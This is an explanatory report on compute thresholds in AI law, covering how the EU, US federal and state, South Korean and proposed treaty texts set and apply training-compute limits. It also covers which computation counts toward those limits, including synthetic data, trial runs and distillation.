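# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the collection of training-run data from developers

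## What a training run is and why regulators count its computation

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations; a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26. The duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft, concern what it can do and the harm it might cause. Regulators count computation because they need an easy way to identify early the few models that deserve this attention. They rely on the developer to calculate the amount from its own records.

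### How developers train a model

The models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At the start of training the parameters are random and the output is noise. For a language model, software splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and scores the error, called the loss. It then works backwards through the model to find the small change to each parameter that would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes. A training run repeats this cycle over billions or trillions of tokens. Each token requires a few arithmetic operations per parameter, so the total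 computation grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

Pre-training, the first and historically the largest stage, runs this cycle on broad data such as web pages and computer code. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, and it produces a base model with wide general knowledge. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller model focused on Italian, discloses unusual detail about this stage. Its developers trained the model on about 2.5 trillion tokens in three phases: 600 billion on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, partly to test the machinery, then 1.5 trillion on 512 chips, then 400 billion with more mathematics and less general web text.

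Post-training shapes the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour answers that scored well. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training used to require relatively little computation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of the computation of pre-training in the usual case and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that post-training took about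 20 per cent of the total for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These estimates are old for this field, and most developers publish no breakdown, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

A developer can also start from an existing model instead of random numbers. *Thomson* (2026) took a model that others had trained and published, continued its pre-training on privately held documents, and then put it through several rounds of post-training. The finished parameters result from computation by two organisations, and the second may not know exactly how much the first used.

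The run that produces a released model also comes after many others. Developers train small versions to see how a design behaves as it grows, generate synthetic data (training data written by another model), and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, notes in its breakdown of OpenAI's spending that engineers often call the experiments before a final run "derisking runs". In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) combined that breakdown with the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs accounted for an estimated 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on computation in 2024, and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's over roughly the following year.

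These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the actual operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, and three companies are a small sample to generalize from. But the same pattern appears at small scale. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that all the cluster jobs that went into building a synthetic dataset used 16,044 chip-hours, of which about 6,145 produced the final version and the rest went to exploratory development. A developer's figure could therefore be several times higher if a law counts experiments as well as the final run.

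### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Writers on AI often confuse this rate with the total.

Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it performs 312 trillion × 604,800 operations, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

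Chips in a training run never sustain their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that training achieves, is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, according to Erben and colleagues. The *EngGPT2* team averaged between 20 and 23 per cent across three training phases.

Three amounts recur in laws and official guidance: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. For scale, the Nvidia H100, a common chip in recent large runs, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format widely used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. In the last column below, the work is spread over 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

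| Training compute | H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation | Time on 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 70,000 | about 4 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 7 million | about 18 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 70 million | about 6 months |

At 20 per cent utilisation the hours double, and at 60 per cent they fall by a third. For comparison with the rows, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP during 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

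### Why regulators chose this measure

Heim and Koessler's paper and the Joint Research Centre study share four reasons for counting computation. Lennart Heim is an author of both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The most important and most disputed reason regulators count training compute is that it tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in Epoch AI's data on 231 language models. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on practical tasks.

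Greater capability can in turn mean greater risk. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will come to rely on it, so its failures can do more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that every step from compute to risk holds only loosely. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. A particular skill can improve suddenly while loss falls steadily. The harm from a given capability also depends heavily on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, conceding this point to Hooker (2024), a critic of compute thresholds whose other objections they answer. The link between compute and capability has also weakened as training methods have changed.

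A less contested reason for counting compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when officials cannot yet test the model or count its users. This matters to officials who want precautions in place during training. The estimate comes from the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips, which a developer has to decide before it commits millions of dollars to a run. The developer can then calculate the final figure before it releases the model.

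In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. A compute provider, a company that rents out training hardware, knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. It can then estimate how large a run could have been, without seeing the architecture or the training data. Testing a model's capabilities requires closer access to the model. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has set up an independent technical means of confirming the training compute that developers report. Officials also have no outside provider to ask when a developer trains in its own data centres.

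Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a threshold tends to exempt universities and small firms and cover companies that can afford compliance. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures are low because they assume a rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, and imply a utilisation of around 70 per cent at the chip's 16-bit speed. At the 40 per cent utilisation in the table above and the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $11 million to $21 million, and one of 10^26 costs ten times as much. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs only $110,000 to $210,000, which many organisations could pay. All of these estimates exclude salaries and trial runs.

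Heim and Koessler add that the amount of training computation is simple to calculate and hard to manipulate. A developer might tune a model's score on a particular test to avoid falling under a rule, but reducing computation without changing its training methods would produce a weaker model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a different group, credits compute with much the same practical strengths. It also lists weaknesses, including that text and image models need vastly different amounts of compute and that compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. It recommends using compute, if at all, as a first filter alongside other measures. Heim and Koessler also recommend a first filter, followed by closer examination of the models it catches. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that they all count training compute,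 with no duties attached to the compute a model uses after release.

### The data behind the number

The total computation used to train a model is enough to tell whether it crosses a compute threshold. An official would want more data to trust that total or to prepare for the next model. The kinds of data differ in who holds them and when they are created.

| Data | Who holds them | Before, during or after the run |
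|---|---|---|
| Compute total | The developer; a compute provider can work out an upper limit for rented chips | Estimate before, running count during, final figure after |
| Chip logs: type and number of chips, hours, utilisation | The developer; on rented hardware the compute provider has the chips and hours | Planned values before, logs from the first day |
| Model size and token count | The developer | Planned values before, final values after |
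| Data sources | The developer | Main selection before, changes between stages during, full list after |
| Future plans: size, date and hardware of coming runs | The developer; a compute provider knows what capacity a customer has reserved | Before |
| Energy use | The operator of the data centre, which may be the developer or a compute provider | Estimate before, meter readings during, total after |
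| Test results | The developer, and any outside testers to whom it gives access | Partial results during, full results after |

The entries for "before" vary considerably in quality. Erben and colleagues estimate that three to twelve months before a large run, a developer knows only an approximate parameter count and an upper limit on its hardware. Small-scale experiments in the last weeks settle more of the design. The developer learns the actual utilisation only once training starts, and the total computation two to six months later. Erben and colleagues inferred these intervals from outside, since companies keep their development processes largely private.

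Erben and colleagues judge that developers guard a model's architecture and the size of its dataset more closely than how heavily they use their chips. A compute provider can help with the less sensitive evidence, but an official who wants to know how many tokens went into a model has to ask the developer.

Developers almost certainly have these records. Erben and colleagues point out that computation is so expensive that any major developer will account for it carefully. A modest project can produce such records too. *EngGPT2*, for example, lists each dataset's share in each phase, the number of chips, the training steps and the average speed per chip.

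The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in knowledge about how developers build general-purpose AI to a lack of public information, and finds these gaps widest for models that companies use only internally. Denain and Wu could add two companies to their comparison only because both had just filed papers for a stock-market listing. Although a compute threshold is a single public number, an official who wants to know whether a model exceeds it depends on private records, most of them kept by the company that would owe the duties.

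## Writing a compute threshold into law

An official who drafts a compute threshold has to choose the number, the legal consequence of crossing it, whether a second test such as cost or revenue applies, and who may change the number later. The EU, the US federal government, California, New York and South Korea have made these choices differently. A developer can therefore be required to notify the European Commission about a very large model, while California requires it only to publish a document.

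### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and contained no compute threshold. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, which the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Spain, which chaired the Council of member states in the second half of that year, proposed tiers instead. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement of 24 October, describes a plan with transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional ones for "very capable" models.

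Five weeks later the talks had stalled. As of 1 December, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, Parliament insisted on requirements and the Commission had proposed two tiers. The Council was divided. Spain also wanted two tiers, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

Compute was proposed late in the debate over the AI Act as a way to separate the law's tiers. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written just after the political agreement, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The lowest would have covered a training run that 16 H100 chips could finish in about two days, and the highest was more than any model at the time had used. A compromise text of 7 December 2023 set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on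 GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted the same day from press reports. Negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

The analysis links the idea to a July 2023 research paper that offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple line above which a model might be dangerous. It also points out that the paper's number stood for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", whereas the Act's stands for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model can be among the most advanced without being dangerous, and an older model can still be dangerous after others have overtaken it.

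Hacker (2023) objected on 9 December that 10^25 was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The European Commission later explained in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the threshold was meant to capture only the most advanced models, which it said cost tens of millions of euros each to train.

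### From 10^22 to 10^23 for general-purpose models

The Act has a lower tier, with lighter duties, that covers all general-purpose AI models. Its articles set no numerical threshold for that tier. A recital, part of the explanatory preamble, suggests that a model counts if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data". Nobody could apply this test without knowing how much data counts as large.

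In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, proposed using a single training-compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the Office argued that training compute already reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so one figure could replace two. It proposed 10^22 FLOP, reasoning that developers typically used about this much to train billion-parameter models that generate text or images. A model above the threshold that could generate either would be presumed to be general-purpose.

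The final version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. According to a footnote, several of the example models behind the first figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches the old figure after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and the new one after about 17 trillion.

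The Commission also replaced the draft's rebuttable presumption with "an indicative criterion", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The final criterion covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft's presumption had not covered speech models. The Commission added them because a model can use language in any form to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

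A model can meet the criterion and still fall outside the tier. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech, which generates text but can do only one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count, in exceptional cases, if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but they show developers how the Commission will enforce the Act.

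According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

### The figures in American and Korean texts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI*, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the most capable model of the day was above the EU threshold but well below the American one, which covered only models that didn't yet exist.

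The order set a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. These models are usually far smaller than general language models, and officials worried that they might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered computing clusters, whatever their owners trained on them, if the chips sat in one data centre on a fast network and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

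State legislators kept 10^26 as the threshold. California used it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed a year later. New York used it in both the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 and the amended law. Belfield writes that 10^26 has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny, which fairly describes American practice but not the EU's.

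The US Treasury chose lower figures because its rule has a different purpose. Its outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. Its thresholds are 10^25 operations for AI systems in general, 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data, and 10^23 for a less strict requirement. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of the companies the Treasury wanted to cover.

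South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are. China may follow. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that also ties scrutiny to training compute.

What a compute threshold covers depends on its unit as well as its size. The American texts use "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act uses floating-point operations alone. Chips can do some AI arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer that trained a model partly in an integer format would, on a literal reading, have fewer operations to count in the EU than in California.

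### What happens when a model crosses the line

Under the EU's *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model is classified as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that places the model on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of open-source models also lose the exemptions they would otherwise have.

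The provider must notify the Commission and may include arguments against the classification. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and should submit test results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It looks at both how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and its achieved or expected performance. The provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with mediocre results has a much better case than the provider of one at 10^26.

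A provider can't remove a dangerous model from the class by showing that safeguards have made it safe, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and needs continuous management. Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties run from the moment the model met the condition for the class. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

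*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the EU's laws on large online companies. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that disputes its designation has to go to court. The Digital Markets Act lets a company submit a rebuttal to the Commission, and the AI Act follows that model. The paper suggests legislators may have wanted to allow rebuttals because so little was known about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

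The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the amount of computation. Estimated cost, training time or energy use can substitute for the computation figure. Another criterion is reach, which the law presumes to be high once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

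American drafters have mostly written the compute threshold into a definition. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it gives developers no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold has unremarkable capabilities. This approach is simpler to administer because officials don't have to weigh benchmark results. However, they also can't exempt a model that used a lot of compute inefficiently, or cover one below the threshold that is as capable as those above it.

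The duties attached to these definitions vary more than the thresholds do. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047 would have gone furthest, requiring developers to have a safety protocol, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down.

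SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None of these documents has to state the training compute, so California officials may not be able to tell from them whether a model used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or ten times that.

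The Treasury's rule places its duties on the investor. An American who invests in a Chinese company must notify the Treasury if the company is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule prohibits the transaction above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the system is trained on biological data. The investor has to find out how much compute the foreign company has used or plans to use, but may have less access to its records than a regulator would have to those of a domestic company.

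In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export control rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips. The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of certain unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

None of the texts described so far forbids developers from training a model above a given size. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest. Both would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they used the compute threshold only to determine which models were subject to that rule.

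### Cost and revenue tests

A second test, based on cost, narrows the group of developers that a compute threshold covers. SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

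At a chip rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP already costs more than $100 million, so the cost test would have excluded almost nobody at first. But if the rent fell to $0.75 an hour and nothing else changed, the same run would cost just over $50 million, and a developer would need nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered. A cost test therefore raises the effective compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper, without any official having to act. The drawback is that the developer's own estimate of market prices can decide a borderline case.

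New York's first version also combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, and it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It had an unusual separate rule for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model was covered if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At the same prices, that is roughly 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the main threshold. The drafters recognised that a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to another model without repeating the computation.

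SB 53 places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose annual gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run because companies already keep audited accounts. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no income. However, a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained an enormous model before selling anything would have only the lighter duties.

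New York adopted California's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. A company that operates in both states can use largely the same definitions. The EU has no cost or revenue test for either of its tiers.

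### Who may change the number

Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has noted that it could also introduce more thresholds. It had not changed the existing threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the latest consolidated text, which includes the amendments of that summer's Digital Omnibus.

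The threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, but in its guidelines the Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a changing group and expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. A provider can therefore argue that a model above the threshold is no longer among the most advanced, even if it clearly would have been in 2023.

The lower EU figure appears only in guidelines, so it is easier to change but has less legal force. The Commission raised it tenfold in the three months between the consultation and the final text, and can revise it again without amending the Act.

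The figures in Executive Order 14110 were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. SB 1047 would have fixed the compute threshold at 10^26 until 2027 and then let a state agency set it, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. In South Korea, the government can amend the decree without returning to parliament.

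The table compares the main texts as they stood in October 2026. The last column matters most to an official who wants to collect data on training runs.

| Text | Status | Number | Second test | Effect of crossing | Must the compute figure be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification and risk duties | Yes, to two significant figures |
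| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | In use, not binding | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates that documentation and copyright duties apply | In technical documentation, which the AI Office can request |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | Not expressly |
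| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, audits, shutdown ability | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published reports; incident reports to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced by amendment | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million; $5 million for distilled models | Safety protocol, incident reports, conditional ban on release | No |
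| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Published framework; incident reports to the state | No |
| US Treasury outbound investment rule | In force since January 2025 | More than 10^23 operations; more than 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data | Investment in a company tied to China | Notification at the lowest figure; prohibition at the higher ones | No duty on the developer; the investor files the notice |
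| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP or more | How advanced and how risky the system is | Risk management across the system's life | The developer submits the results of its risk management |

### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

Some proposals for treaties would ban training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI, all from researchers or campaigners rather than governments. Four leave the threshold open, and the other four would ban anyone from training a model above a set total, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

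The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. The separate limit on post-training covers developers that start from an existing model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25. Either proposal would have prohibited Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both ban training above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25, so Llama 3.1 405B would have needed a licence.

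These two proposals also cap computing speed, which limits how quickly anyone could exceed the cap on total compute. A cluster running at Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At the cap of 10^19 FLOP/s proposed by Miotti and colleagues, it would take just over three years, so their speed cap would stop most developers long before the cap on total compute did.

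Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, as opposed to prohibition, at 10^22 FLOP, or at any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that hidden facilities become much harder to find as a threshold falls, and a cluster of this size would fit in an ordinary server room. The European Commission abandoned the 10^22 FLOP figure in 2025, after finding that the models near it came largely from universities and non-profits.

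## Deciding which computation counts

Applying a threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires deciding which operations to count. The same model can fall below the threshold or well above it, depending on whether the total includes computation used for trial runs, generating synthetic data and models that help to train other models.

### The Act and the Commission's list

Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training but doesn't define it. Under recital 111, this covers whatever a developer does to make the model more capable before releasing it, and the examples given are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Because synthetic data generation is included, a developer may have to count operations that didn't involve the model it is reporting on. The recital leaves open how far back the count should go, for example whether it includes training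 the model that generated the data, which also contributed indirectly.

In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. It chose a general rule because training methods vary too much and change too quickly for a complete list of what to count. The total must include compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, compute used to generate private synthetic data, and compute used to train any existing parameters that the provider builds into the model.

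The annex also gives examples of computation that providers may leave out, with a warning that the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments whose results they discard
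- training a parent model for use in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations whose results the software had deleted to save memory

These rules define cumulative compute, which determines whether a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission uses a narrower measure that covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer may therefore need two totals for one model. If it trains a small model on private synthetic data, it can arguably leave out the compute used to generate that data when it checks the 10^23 criterion, but has to include it when it checks 10^25.

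The Commission also counts compute over a longer period than the recital, which covers only compute used before deployment. In its guidelines, it asks providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and continues after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if its provider later trains it with another 1.5 × 10^24.

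### A test based on reuse

Erben and colleagues proposed a more precise test in their study for the Joint Research Centre. The developer counts each piece of computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state.

Erben and colleagues decide whether to count the computation used to produce training data by asking whether the data could be reused. They exclude it if another developer could train a different model on the same data, and count it if the data are useful mainly to this model at this point in its training. They also propose a practical exemption: a developer needn't track operations in detail if together they use less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the authority asks for them.

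The study has no legal force, and its editors state that it gives its authors' opinion rather than the Commission's. The guidelines aren't binding either, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to restrict access to models and to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The amendments to the Act that summer didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). A developer should therefore follow the guidelines wherever they differ from the study. If it thinks the guidelines misread the Act, it would have to persuade the Court of Justice.

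The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the hard cases. Some entries are inferences from the general rules, because neither document explicitly covers every case.

| Computation | Guidelines | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if other models could use the data |
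| Abandoned trial runs | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Running the teacher | Counts if its outputs are private | Counts unless the outputs are reusable data |
| Training models that a developer then merges | Counts for all of them | Counts for all of them, with a shared base counted once |
| Training models that a developer then builds into a mixture of experts | Counts for all of them | Counts only for the largest |
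| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training a reward model or value function | Doesn't count | Counts only if it trains together with the main model |

### Synthetic data

The two documents disagree most about private synthetic data. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of synthetic text to train a model with 70 billion parameters. It generates ten trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text uses about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tokens uses 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the study's rules, the developer would report only the training compute. Under the guidelines, it would also report the compute used to generate the text, for a total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times as much.

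Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting the compute used to generate training data, but they see practical problems with doing so. A developer might generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, so the compute behind each training example could vary widely. The European Commission dealt with this by counting every sample. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Neither Erben and colleagues nor the Commission counts the compute used to train the model that generated the samples.

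Developers often don't know how much compute was used to generate the data they train on. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers disclose nothing about compute. Under the guidelines, a company that buys a similar dataset privately would have to count the compute used to generate it, but could only guess the amount. The Commission accepts approximations if the provider explains them. Erben and colleagues warn against treating developers that generate their own data differently from those that get it elsewhere.

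The exclusion for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish the synthetic data they generate. The Commission excludes this data because synthetic text on the web may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That makes sense for a developer that collects the text, but the developer that generated it knows it is synthetic. On a literal reading, the developer in the example could cut its total from 8.5 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP by publishing its dataset. Few companies would give away valuable training data for this reason alone, but one close to the threshold might consider it.

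### Abandoned trial runs

Leaving out trial runs excludes a great deal of computation. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues justify the exclusion by comparing trial runs with earlier published research, which also informs a new model without adding to its compute total. An official who wants to know how much effort a company put into its technology would need a different measure.

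The exclusion ends when the developer reuses the results. If engineers continue training from the parameters of a trial run, the trial's computation counts under both documents. The line is less clear for synthetic data. In the *It's All Training* project, most of the chip-hours went to exploratory development. Under the guidelines, roughly the hours that produced the final dataset would count, including the part of those hours that went to samples the team later rejected. A failed experiment doesn't count if the team discards its results, but the annex doesn't cover the case where a team keeps a few good samples from an experiment that mostly failed.

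### Distillation from a teacher model

Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher, the model whose outputs a smaller student learns from, can greatly reduce the student's total. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student uses about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and running the teacher uses about 8.1 × 10^23, so the total under the guidelines is below 10^24 FLOP. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

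Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run a teacher model when it gives a student model its probabilities for each possible next token, because they regard those probabilities as part of the student's training. They exclude this compute when the teacher writes ordinary text that could train any model, under their rule for reusable data. They still list distillation as an unsolved accounting problem. They argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute used to train the teacher ends up as ability in the student, and that counting all of it would treat a weak student like its teacher.

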